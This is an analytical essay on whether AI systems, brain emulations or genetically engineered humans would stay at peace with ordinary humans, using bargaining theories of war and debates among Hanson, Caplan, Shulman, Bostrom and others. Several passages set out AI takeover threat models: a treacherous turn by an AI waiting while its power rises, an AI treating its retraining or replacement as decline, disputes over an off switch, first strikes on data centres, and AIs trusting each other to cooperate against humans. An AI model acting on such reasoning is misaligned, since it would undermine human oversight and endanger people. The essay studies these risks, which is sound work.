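Disagreement can't explain every war. Powell noted that in long civil wars the two sides usually learn each other's strengths within a few years but keep fighting. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Commitment problems can arise even when the sides agree completely about their chances of winning.

The most important example for AI is a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. Suppose the pot is worth 1 in the first period and 9 in all later periods combined, and war would destroy 20 percent of the total. The newcomer has a 50 percent chance of winning now and will have a 95 percent chance from the second period on.

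If humans fight now, they have an even chance of winning the 8 that survives the war, which is worth 4.

If humans keep the peace, the most they can get in the first period is the whole pot, worth 1. After that, the newcomer could expect 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent of the pot, by going to war, so it will never settle for less. This leaves humans at most 24 percent of the later periods' total value of 9, or 2.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.16 to them.

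Humans do better by attacking, even though they know the war will destroy a fifth of everything. The newcomer also expects 4 from the war, whereas an equal split in every period would have given each side 5. It would promise such a split today, but once it could get 76 percent by fighting, it would have no selfish reason to keep accepting 50, and humans can foresee this.

Fearon stressed that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. He gave the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

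This is a problem for the comparison argument, which asks whether the newcomers would attack, because here ordinary humans start the war. They would attack any selfish newcomer whose power was rising fast enough. But the newcomer's values still matter, because a newcomer that cared about people, or about keeping its word, could make a promise that humans would have reason to believe. Shared values could therefore make a deal hold, even if the two sides made it mainly to avoid the damage of war.

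Whether bargaining fails depends on how fast power shifts. If the newcomer's chance of winning rose only to about 83 percent in the second period, humans could do as well from peace as from war. If it rose from 50 to 95 percent in steps of 5 points, and the two sides could revise the deal at each step, the newcomer could always offer humans enough to make waiting worthwhile. Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts more in one period than the savings from peace can cover. But even after a slow shift, humans would end up with only 4 to 24 percent, having lost influence peacefully.

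Engineered humans would gain power over decades, as each generation grew up and entered politics, business and the army, so governments would have many chances to adjust. Emulations and AI could shift the balance of power within months if enough hardware were available, and a legislature might not have time to revise a deal even once. Goldstein adds that AI abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers scale up training, and that AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up the shift.

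Fearon's and Powell's models also predict that the rising side will keep the peace, since it will be stronger later. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) gives Germany and Japan in the Second World War as exceptions, because both went to war when they were weak and rising. Still, the prediction supports the idea of a treacherous turn, because an AI with almost any goals would have a reason to wait while its power was growing.

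However, a particular AI system could be the declining side even while AI as a whole becomes stronger, because its developers might retrain it or replace it with a more capable system that has different goals.

Some deals are difficult because the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein thinks an off switch would cause a similar dispute. Whether the AI let people keep the switch or people gave it up, the side that conceded would lose the means to resist the other's next demand.

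Bargaining can also fail if striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked first and 40 percent if it waited. Peace is safe only if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 30 percent of the value of what they are fighting over. Emulations and AI would both depend on data centres that people could bomb or switch off, and both might be able to copy themselves elsewhere before anyone noticed. Engineered humans living in the same towns as everyone else would have much less to gain from going first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars on its own, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. It does leave less room for a deal when there is already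 another obstacle to bargaining.

### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third cause of war affects how far a war spreads more than how it starts. Enemies often respect some limits, such as avoiding nuclear weapons or confining the fighting to one region, as the United States and China did in Korea. They usually can't enforce these limits, so they rely on focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to choose them. For example, a river is a better place to stop than an arbitrary line in a field.

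Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Many familiar limits on war depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. A country has a selfish reason to spare its enemy's cities if it wants the enemy to spare its own. AI might have no cities or children to protect, and a ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Some of its data centres would be inside human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing other people.

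This is the weakest of Goldstein's three explanations. Fearon thought two states could easily solve a pure coordination problem by talking. Powell also found coordination failure a poor explanation of war, because it doesn't explain why the sides would end up with the outcome they both like less. Humans and AI could talk too. Today's AI systems were trained on a great deal of text about the Geneva Conventions, so they could recognise the usual limits on warfare even if they had less to gain from them.

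Engineered humans would have the same kinds of homes and families to lose as everyone else. Emulations would remember having them and understand why people care about them. But an emulation with a recent backup might lose only a few hours of memory in an attack that would kill a biological person, so a rule against killing civilians would protect the two sides unequally.

### Goldstein's remedies

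Goldstein's 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, partly inspired by an exchange between Barnett and Dai, concludes that there is a significant chance of war between humans and AI with human-level power. That chance is hard to quantify because these failures don't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

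He proposes a remedy for each cause. To reduce disagreement, people should measure AI capabilities better, run war games and design AI systems that analyse evidence much as people do. To slow the power shift, they should limit the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving AI systems. Stopping such work would now reverse current practice, since AI already does a growing share of the leading developers' research.

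To create focal points, he suggests making AI more like us. AI systems could have physical bodies, a clear division between civilian and military systems, and a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a list of the retaliation each act of war would bring. People could announce in advance which computing cluster they would destroy in response to an attack on each city.

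Some of these proposals work against each other. Goldstein wants AI systems to have varied designs and to identify with existing countries, so that they would struggle to unite against humanity, but an AI state would give them a government through which to unite. He also favours bringing AI into democratic institutions and giving it legal rights that would make trade easier.

His case for humanlike AI suggests that similarity could help explain peace, apart from shared values or the cost of war. Two selfish groups that are alike could find it easier to judge each other's strength and agree on limits. If so, the cost of war would give human newcomers and AI the same reason to want a deal, but AI would find it harder to reach one.

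### Can humans and AI make promises to each other?

Dai thought that a lack of credible assurances was more likely to cause war than disagreement about the odds. He asked how people would know that the AI side wouldn't take everything from them once it was stronger. If AIs designed a mechanism to prevent this, people would also have to know that it wasn't a trick. And if war would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake, a safeguard that used up more than 20 percent would be worse than fighting. Dai expected that without good assurances, people who agreed to peace would lose their property before long, as unproductive classes often have in the past.

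AIs might be better than people at making promises to each other. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AIs could commit themselves to programs for deciding what to demand and when to fight. One AI could train itself to follow a rule, then let the other check that it had done so using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings. The rule could be conditional, such as accepting an equal split unless the other side would give in completely.

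Such commitments can also cause conflict. If one AI locks in a demand for 50 percent and the other locks in 70 percent before either learns of the other's demand, neither can back down. People might also be unable to check a commitment that another AI could verify easily. AIs could then trust each other more than humans could trust any of them, which would make it easier for them to cooperate against us.

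AIs also have good reasons to distrust people. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers routinely test AI systems in invented situations and control almost everything the systems see. No law forbids defrauding an AI. A system that receives a generous offer might reasonably suspect that it is another test.

The draft proposes that a developer reserve special tags for statements it vouches for, remove the tags from anything users type, and publish regular reports on whether it has kept to the policy. Lukas Finnveden proposed vouching for statements this way in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Under the draft, the developer would also store the weights of every deployed model so it could later compensate a system that had suffered by helping people. An AI would still need to believe the policy was real, even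 though it would have read about the policy in training data the developer chose.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that are misaligned but too weak to have a good chance of taking over, and that might help people stop more dangerous systems later. An AI that doubts it will receive its reward will demand a larger one. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that people will deliver, for example, they must offer about twice as much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that neither has to trust the other for decades. Such deals could be useful while AI is weak, but they would not stop a stronger AI from demanding new terms later.

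Countries face a similar problem with each other. If one country seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, its rivals may consider a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses including respect for other countries' sovereignty in the specifications for how AI systems should behave. But training doesn't always make a system follow its specification, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to a rival that a system does so. Rivals would have to trust both the government's promise and the AI system's behavior.

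Engineered humans could sign contracts as other people do, and courts could punish them for breaking those contracts unless engineered humans came to control the courts. Emulations would start with the reputations of the people they were copied from, which no AI would have. But an emulation could change after making a promise, because someone edited it or because it lived through a century of experience in a single year. Friends who trusted the original person might still wonder whether the promise bound every copy.

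## Would emulations live peacefully with ordinary humans?

The most detailed forecast of a world with emulations is peaceful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulations are the first cheap software able to do any job a person can do, and works out the effects on wages, cities and law. Competition between copies would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of running an emulation, and every ordinary human would have to retire.

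Robin Hanson says ordinary humans would retire rich, at least as a group, because they would own everything at the start and the economy would then grow extremely fast. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he adds that emulations would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. He also advises people to make sure they have assets or insurance, since anyone who lived on wages alone would lose their income.

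Even in this forecast, humans lose influence peacefully. Hanson assumes the economy would double every month. If humans spent part of their returns, so that their wealth doubled only every five weeks, they would own a third of everything after a year and about 11 percent after two.

### Why emulations might leave the retirees alone

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson observes that we don't kill retirees and take their property, because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone relies on, and because many of us have retired parents and friends. He hopes emulations would leave humans and their property alone for similar reasons, if they relied on the same systems as humans and kept social ties to them. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan quotes this passage in a critical review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*.

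Hanson expects that emulations would also have to retire, running more slowly after a career of perhaps a century of their own experience. A slow emulation living on its savings would be about as easy to rob as a human, so working emulations would have a selfish reason to protect the property rights of the weak.

Peace would depend largely on how easily emulations could seize human property without endangering their own. If human and emulation savings sat in the same funds, under the same courts, seizing the human part would make every other owner wonder who was next. Emulations could take everything without raising that worry if humans had their own banks and land registries.

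Hanson has long argued that good law matters more for peace than shared values. He points out that someone choosing a country to retire in would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft rather than consult a survey of the residents' values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he writes that people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently. The others only have to be similar enough to us to use these methods. He was writing about robots in general, so he means this to cover AI systems as well as emulations.

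One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts that trade works well between people who each want good things for themselves, but argues that an AI that wanted us to do well would be worth far more to us than a trading partner. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the trading partner would attack. Enforcement is a more serious problem. Once emulations staffed the police and the army, human property would be safe only if some emulations were willing to enforce the law against others. Hanson hopes they would do this because they would need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. This is plausible if many groups of emulations fear each other, but much less plausible if one group has no serious rivals.

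Hanson's two reasons for peace apply differently to AI. The fear of damaging a shared legal system is a version of Barnett's second premise, and any newcomer that depended on that system, including an AI, could share it. The other reason is that emulations would have parents and friends among the humans, which AI systems would not have from the start.

### Caplan's objection

Caplan thinks the retiree argument is much weaker than it looks, because emulations would live through millennia in a single calendar year. He calculates that even if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent.

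If the risk is the same for every generation, the chance that at least one of *n* generations does it is

1 − 0.995^*n*

Caplan's 40 percent therefore requires about a hundred generations in a year. He doesn't say how long a generation is, and the answer makes a large difference. At a thousand times human speed:

| Length of an emulation generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
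|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

The last row fits Hanson's scenario best, since his emulations work for about a century. But even then the chance would reach 63 percent over a twenty-year human retirement.

The 0.5 percent is an illustration, and Caplan gives no evidence for it. He also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. If the main uncertainty is whether the legal system can protect humans at all, most of the danger comes early, and each peaceful generation is a reason to expect the next to be peaceful too.

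Hanson didn't make either objection. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he answered that Caplan had read more reassurance into the passage than it offered, since "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two, and said he could tell readers little about what would happen to humans afterwards. In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson to explain what was wrong with it. This overstated Caplan's own result, a 40 percent chance of losing property. Still, Hanson's answer concedes a good deal, because two years of peace would be short for human retirees, even if it would be a very long time for emulations.

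### Copies that trust each other

Hanson's legal argument relies on emulations having rivals among themselves. Shulman's paper on superorganisms gives a reason to doubt that they would.

Shulman describes how an organisation could create loyal emulations. It would put one emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect its software, and save it in a state in which it was reliably loyal. Copies of that saved state could then staff an entire army, police force or civil service. After working briefly, each copy would agree to be deleted and a fresh copy would replace it, so none would have time to change its mind. A plotter surrounded by recent copies of itself would have much less reason than a human plotter to worry that one of the group would go to the authorities.

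Some emulations might agree to be deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. An emulation that thinks this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening if a copy from last night carries on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

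He then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would treat the losses as routine deletions and replace the dead as it built new hardware. At Hanson's growth rate of one doubling a month, it would regain its old size in less than four months.

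The example has only two powers, which makes attacking look safer than it would be. If there were a third, the victor would spend those four months with a tenth of its strength, beside a neighbour that had just watched it exterminate its rival. It might also recover far more slowly, because backups wouldn't restore its power stations and chip factories.

Hanson doubts that loyal copies would form such large blocs. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that teams and firms share values to a considerable degree, but nations do so much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A clan can prevent drift by repeatedly resetting its members to a single saved state, but it then has to use a generalist for every job and loses much of its ability to innovate. He expects groups somewhat larger than today's organisations,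 held together mostly by contracts and property rights, but none on the scale of a civilisation.

This is a good argument against one clan running the whole economy, but a clan could start a war without doing so. Guards and soldiers need a narrower range of skills than an economy does, and a clan that supplied only a country's army and police might be able to seize the country.

Copying could also make peace easier to keep. Shulman imagines two rival states that want a treaty on dangerous technology but can't trust each other to obey it. They could form inspection teams from copies of emulations that each side trusts and run them inside open-source, tamper-resistant software. The teams could send only short, public messages, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from taking military secrets home, so each state could safely let them inspect everything. Human governments have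 no equally good way to verify a treaty between them. Ordinary humans would benefit only if they could check the software and trusted some of the inspectors, who might be copies of their own officials.

### A billion years of work in a year

Hanson expects emulations typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed, although the first ones would run near ours. At that speed, a million copies of one person could do the following in a calendar year:

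1,000,000 copies × 1,000 years each = 1,000,000,000 person-years of work

The world has roughly 3.7 billion workers, so this is more than a quarter of all the work humanity does in a year. A government that waited a weekend to act on a suspicious report would give each copy about five and a half years to prepare.

Running an emulation a thousand times faster takes about a thousand times as much hardware, so the million fast copies would need as much hardware as a billion copies running at human speed. Even the brain model on the LineShine supercomputer, which was far simpler than an emulation, needed millions of processor cores. So a clan this large is a long way off, even if the first emulation comes soon.

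The speed of physical processes also limits much of war. If a tenth of the time in a weapons project is spent waiting for concrete to set, ships to arrive and factories to make chips, then thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster. Fast emulations would have their greatest advantage in cyberattacks, which involve much less waiting.

Speed could cause conflict even if the emulations never planned an attack. If they ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience 250 years while a parliament took three months to ratify a treaty. By then they might be far stronger and want different terms. Humans who foresaw this would have a motive to attack early, as in any fast shift of power.

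The difference in speed would also weaken the friendships in Hanson's argument. If a human took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost seventeen hours to an emulation at full speed. The emulation could slow down to talk, but its colleagues would get through weeks of work while it spent an hour talking with its mother. After a few calendar years, most fast emulations might not know any ordinary human well.

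### Who gets copied

Peace with emulations seems likely in large part because most people live peacefully with their neighbours. But most people may be a poor guide to how emulations would behave, since most of the emulations in Hanson's forecast are copies of the best few hundred workers. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have a trait found in only one person in a million, so those few hundred workers could all share a trait that rare.

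Selection would begin with who gets scanned. Since scanning destroys the brain, living volunteers would have to accept the death of their bodies. Hanson finds some comfort in this, arguing in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. Relying on volunteers would also favour people with an unusual attitude to risk, and perhaps people with little to leave behind.

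After that, emulations willing to copy and delete themselves freely would outcompete the rest. Suppose 1 percent of emulations are willing and their numbers double every month, while the other 99 percent double every two months. After a year, the willing group would make up 39 percent of all emulations. Shulman expects the same competition between countries. A country that restricted copying could fall far behind within weeks, so others might drop their own restrictions or risk defeat.

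Caplan thinks owners would select humble workaholics who served without complaint, and that such emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity even in the long run. He predicts expropriation only if emulations are as Hanson describes them. Hanson replies that past workers put up with far longer hours and more orders than foragers would have, but were still recognisably human. He thinks the best model for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't known for being meek.

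If Caplan is right about docility, an army of a million emulations would never refuse an order, so it would be no threat to its commander but could seriously threaten everyone else. Coups are harder today partly because the plotters need thousands of soldiers to go along with them, whereas with emulations they would need only one docile soldier to copy.

### What editing could do to motives

The peaceful forecast assumes that people couldn't change emulations much. Hanson stipulates in the book that people still understand brains too poorly to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. This keeps his emulations human enough for him to apply ordinary economics and psychology to them.

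Shulman expects much more experimentation. Researchers could alter an emulation's software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They could try thousands of variations on copies, keep the few that worked better and delete the rest. Most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. But competition could push everyone to adopt a change that made workers more productive at some risk to their sanity or values, because a group that refused might no longer be able to afford its hardware.

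Testing would catch some kinds of damage much more easily than others. If an edit ruined an emulated engineer's ability to do algebra, her employer would notice quickly. But if it made her slightly less troubled by other people's suffering, she might pass every test and do excellent work for years. After fifty such edits, she could be far more capable than the woman who was scanned, but very different from her in the traits that matter for peace.

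Emulations could also change without any editing. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, so we don't know what living that long would do to someone's loyalties. Resetting emulations to a saved copy, as Shulman describes, would prevent this drift but preserve whatever motives the saved copy had, good or bad. A ruler could use resets to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

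### The race to be first

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds. If computing power is the last thing missing, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and people will have time to adjust as processors improve. If fast processors are already plentiful when researchers solve the last biological problem, whoever solves it could run thousands of copies almost immediately. They therefore think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, on slower processors. Processors have become much faster since 2014, and a human emulation still seems to be decades away, so by their reasoning the delay has increased the danger.

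They suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Many different people would presumably find it harder to act together than copies of whoever won the race would.

Computer security matters at least as much in Eckersley and Sandberg's account, because an emulation needs processor time to exist. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors from theft. If owners can't, an attacker who broke into a data centre could delete an army of emulations and run its own in their place within minutes, which would give each side a strong reason to strike first. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour researchers publishing their methods, which would stop one group from getting far ahead, but they warn that this openness could be more dangerous if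 computers are impossible to secure.

### Emulations first, then AI

Even if emulations were peaceful, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out, they might then build AI, and humanity would face a second transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*, sets out his reasons for thinking that this second transition would be easier than going straight to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary humans. If some emulations were smarter than we are, they might also be better at working out how to control the AI. And the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without a rival close behind.

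But two risky transitions can easily be worse than one. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and the arrival of emulations carries 10 percent. Emulations would then have to cut the risk from AI to below about 11 percent to lower the total risk. Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that adding a second transition made the overall effect unclear. Similarly, Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, described emulation as "not a stable resting point", though it might help in building safe AI.

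So far, AI has come before human emulations. If emulations arrive in a world where AI already does most of the work, they may never become powerful enough to threaten anyone. Their good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what a stronger newcomer would do.

### Faithful copies and partial ones

The claims so far about an emulation's human motives assume that the copy is accurate. Bostrom worried that attempts to emulate a brain could instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. He also noted that an emulation might need to be a more exact copy to inherit human values than to do useful work.

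This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a company has a good scan of an accountant's brain but doesn't understand how her neurons change as she learns. It fills the gap with machine learning and adjusts the model until it does her job well. The model may be indistinguishable from her for half a minute at a time, but over months, the learning rules the company invented would shape its memories and attachments, and it could become someone, or something, quite different. The company would have little commercial reason to notice if the model still did the accounting well.

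Drugs and lack of sleep can alter a person's mood, judgement and self-control while leaving her able to speak and reason. An emulation with small errors in its simulated brain chemistry might differ permanently from the original person in similar ways. Customers could pay for its skills long before anyone had established that it still had the original person's conscience.

Bostrom doubted that even a perfect copy of a human would be safe, since humans are often not very nice. Some have done great harm, which is a reason to choose carefully whom to emulate, as Shulman recommends, but this is hard to do when developers are racing each other.

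### How far the first premise holds

Barnett's first premise is most convincing for faithful, unedited copies of many different people, running at close to human speed. They would have families and bank accounts among ordinary humans, and no bloc to join. The premise is much less convincing for a single clan that has spent a thousand subjective years editing itself. Barnett asks about a civilisation of emulations vastly more powerful than ordinary humans, and emulations would most likely become that powerful through copying, speed and editing. People who confidently predict peace may be picturing emulations that resemble their friends, which fits the early years better than the later ones.

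AI systems share nearly all of the features that could turn emulations against us. Developers already run many copies of the same system, and in the seminar abstract *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extends his argument about copies to intelligent software in general. Developers also routinely retrain AI systems, whereas editing a person would at least cause a scandal. They are already racing each other. Hanson's hope also partly applies, since AI systems could come to depend on the same courts and banks as everyone else. AI systems would lack only an emulation's origin in a particular person's brain, with that person's attachments.

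The accountant's imperfect copy might therefore be a better test of the comparison argument. Anyone who expects a million imperfect copies to live peacefully with us, without knowing whether they kept her conscience, must believe that something other than human motives will restrain them. That person has little reason to deny that the same thing could restrain AI. But someone who trusts only the faithful copy is relying on the accountant's conscience, which is no reason to trust an AI.

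## Would genetically engineered humans live peacefully with everyone else?

Three legal scholars predicted violence between engineered and ordinary humans 22 years before Barnett asked about it. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued that cloning would lead people to try to make "better" children. Success would create a new human species or subspecies, whose members would probably regard ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the engineered humans first.

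A draft treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, was meant to prevent conflict between genetically engineered humans and everyone else. Countries that joined would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose DNA someone had deliberately changed in an inheritable way. No country could exempt itself from any article. The draft would still have allowed embryo selection.

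Most critics of genetic enhancement worry about things other than conflict between enhanced people and everyone else. *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* (Kornienko, 2025) lists inequality, the child's autonomy and a revival of eugenics. It also cites a more drastic fear, from Annas and colleagues, that enhancement could endanger the whole species.

Annas and colleagues give only about a paragraph to how the violence would start. They mention a series of novels and take the idea of two human species from the biologist Lee Silver, who expected a "GenRich" class to separate from the "naturals". They offer no evidence that engineered humans would feel contempt for everyone else, or that contempt would lead to killing, although the history of conquest offers some. Their fear of a first strike by ordinary humans is better founded, because such a strike requires no contempt on either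 side. As in any power shift, a group that expects to be much weaker in thirty years may prefer to fight now.

They also think human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species. A transhumanist reply, IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, bases rights on being a person instead, so engineered and ordinary humans would have the same rights even if they were different species. But people often violate rights that others plainly have, so equal rights don't show that the two groups would live in peace.

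### Bostrom's reply

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) disputed the prediction of violence. Bostrom accepted that there is always a risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery or slaughter, but argued that modern societies have laws, courts and police to prevent this, and that these protect even people who could never defend themselves. Since such societies already contain people of very different abilities, he saw no reason why adding people with greater abilities should make them break down.

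He also doubted that there would be two distinct groups. Parents would choose different enhancements, or none, so he expected engineered humans to form a continuum that overlapped with everyone else. How much they overlapped would depend on how large the gains were. Suppose each group's IQ scores have the usual standard deviation of 15 points:

| Average advantage of engineered humans | Ordinary humans who score above the average engineered human |
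|---|---|
| 7 points | 32% |
| 21 points | 8% |
| 45 points | 0.1% |
| 100 points | Fewer than one person in the world |

Bostrom is clearly right about the gains that embryo selection offers today. With a gain of 45 points, the two groups would barely overlap, unless many families had chosen smaller gains and their children fell in between. Families are most likely to make such a range of choices if the technology is cheap and spreads gradually. Annas and colleagues thought equal access was "pie in the sky" in a world where most people lacked modern medical care.

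Bostrom adds that the tallest 90 percent of people could already kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent but don't. This is a weaker argument, because being tall gives people little reason to act together. If engineering were expensive, engineered humans would have wealthy parents, and might attend the same schools and support whichever party defended their parents' choices. They would be more like a social class than like tall people. Bostrom's example, like Barnett's example of Iceland, shows only that most possible coalitions never form.

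Bostrom made an exception for a person or small group capable of taking over the planet. He said that anyone who created such a being would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this problem within a few decades. So he relied on institutions where the difference in power was moderate, and on good motives where it was extreme. Barnett's second premise, that peace comes mainly from the losses of war, is supposed to hold in the extreme case too.

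### Would much smarter people accept equal rights?

Engineered humans might take morality seriously and still conclude that ordinary humans matter less than engineered ones. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks this would be a mistake. On his view, a person is anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable, and be held accountable themselves. Everyone who passes that threshold has the same moral status, just as every adult citizen has one vote, however well informed. Greater intelligence would make a person more capable without raising their moral status.

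Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there may be another threshold higher up. He compares moral status to the classes at a language school. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, and only a large enough improvement moves a student to the advanced class. Perhaps all humans have equal moral status because they all fall within one class, and much more intelligent people would belong to the next. Agar calls such beings post-persons.

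In practice, the difference would affect when it is permissible to sacrifice someone. Most people accept that it can be right to kill a few innocent people if that is the only way to save a great many. Agar's example is sacrificing some workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he suggests that killing a post-person could require saving more lives than killing an ordinary person would. Agar also thinks post-persons might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for large benefits to themselves, and not only in emergencies.

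Buchanan objects that nobody has described the ability that would give someone this higher status. Agar answers that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, because anyone who fully understood such an ability would already have it. He thinks we should give weight to the sincere judgement of beings much smarter than us, just as a moderately good mathematics student trusts a better student about a surprising result. Agar does not welcome this conclusion, and he argues that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons.

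The chance of conflict would depend more on what engineered humans believed than on whether Buchanan or Agar was right. Agar's advice to defer to them would be dangerous, because ordinary humans could not tell a real moral discovery from a convenient excuse. An engineered human who argued that engineered humans deserve more would gain a great deal if others agreed, unlike the better student in mathematics, who usually gains nothing when others accept her proof. The prospect of that gain might lead the engineered human to sincerely believe a bad argument.

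### The superbabies dispute

In 2025, the post *How to make superbabies* on the forum LessWrong set off a long argument about whether engineered humans would be safe. The post proposed using embryo selection and gene editing to produce much healthier and more intelligent children. Some supporters hoped these children would grow up to work out how to make AI safe.

One critic replied that a common fear about AI applies even better to engineered humans. People often mistreat animals they consider less intelligent, and a more intelligent kind of human might treat us the same way. Another reader pointed out that people with IQs above 160 do not consider people below 100 morally worthless. Most people also accept that it would be wrong to kill someone with an IQ of 60, even though that person may need a lot of help to live. These attitudes are good evidence about engineered humans within or slightly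 above the present range of intelligence, but weaker evidence about people with an IQ of 250, since Agar's view also predicts equality among everyone alive today.

Supporters argued that most of what would make engineered humans safe is already in place. They would still have fear, love, empathy and guilt, and would depend on other people for care and most of their knowledge. They would also be open to working out shared values with others. One supporter estimated that about 99 percent of people are kind or at least not actively harmful. He therefore thought that light selection for kindness and a decent childhood might be enough in most cases.

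A critic found the 99 percent figure hard to reconcile with the wars and genocides of the twentieth century, and guessed that at least 20 percent of Americans would support serious harm to him or to people he cared about. Both numbers are guesses about different things. Someone can be considerate to everyone he meets and still vote for a government that starts a war. Even if 99 percent is right, a million engineered humans would include 10,000 harmful ones, and the danger they posed would depend largely on how many others followed them. Another reader guessed that 97 percent of people are not sociopaths, but only about 60 percent would avoid teaming up with one.

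The deeper disagreement was about power. Critics argued that most people seem nice because they have little power and others can hold them to account. They said nobody would trust an AI system with the world's armies just because it had behaved well in a locked laboratory, and they saw no reason to judge people more generously. They thought greater intelligence would make ordinary conflicts between people more destructive without making anyone crueller. A supporter replied that one brilliant person could do far less damage than a runaway AI. A critic then asked what would happen if a group of engineered humans found each other and became friends.

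GeneSmith, who co-wrote the post, considered it a huge advantage that people can't rapidly improve themselves. An engineered human can't buy ten times as much brain or test changes on a copy of herself. A critic replied that early humans couldn't do this either, and that this didn't protect the other apes. That is a good reply to the question of whether ordinary humans will eventually lose influence. It is weaker evidence about violence by people alive at the time, because the human advantage over apes grew over a very long period.

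### Engineering personality

Parents may be able to raise their children's intelligence long before they can make them kinder. A polygenic score works well only if each variant has roughly the same effect regardless of the embryo's other variants. GeneSmith said this is largely true of intelligence, but that personality depends much more on particular combinations of genes. Predicting personality would probably take data on at least a few million people. Anomaly (2024) says in *Creating Future People* that genes strongly influence empathy and self-control. Both can be right, because a trait can depend heavily on genes and still be hard to predict by adding up the effects of individual variants.

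One reader of *How to make superbabies* thought this sounded a lot like AI, where making minds more capable is the easy problem, making them good is the hard one, and people are rushing ahead on the easy one. The comparison is partly fair, but a person engineered only for intelligence still gets a human personality from her parents' genes and her upbringing. An AI system has no such default if its developers do nothing about its motives.

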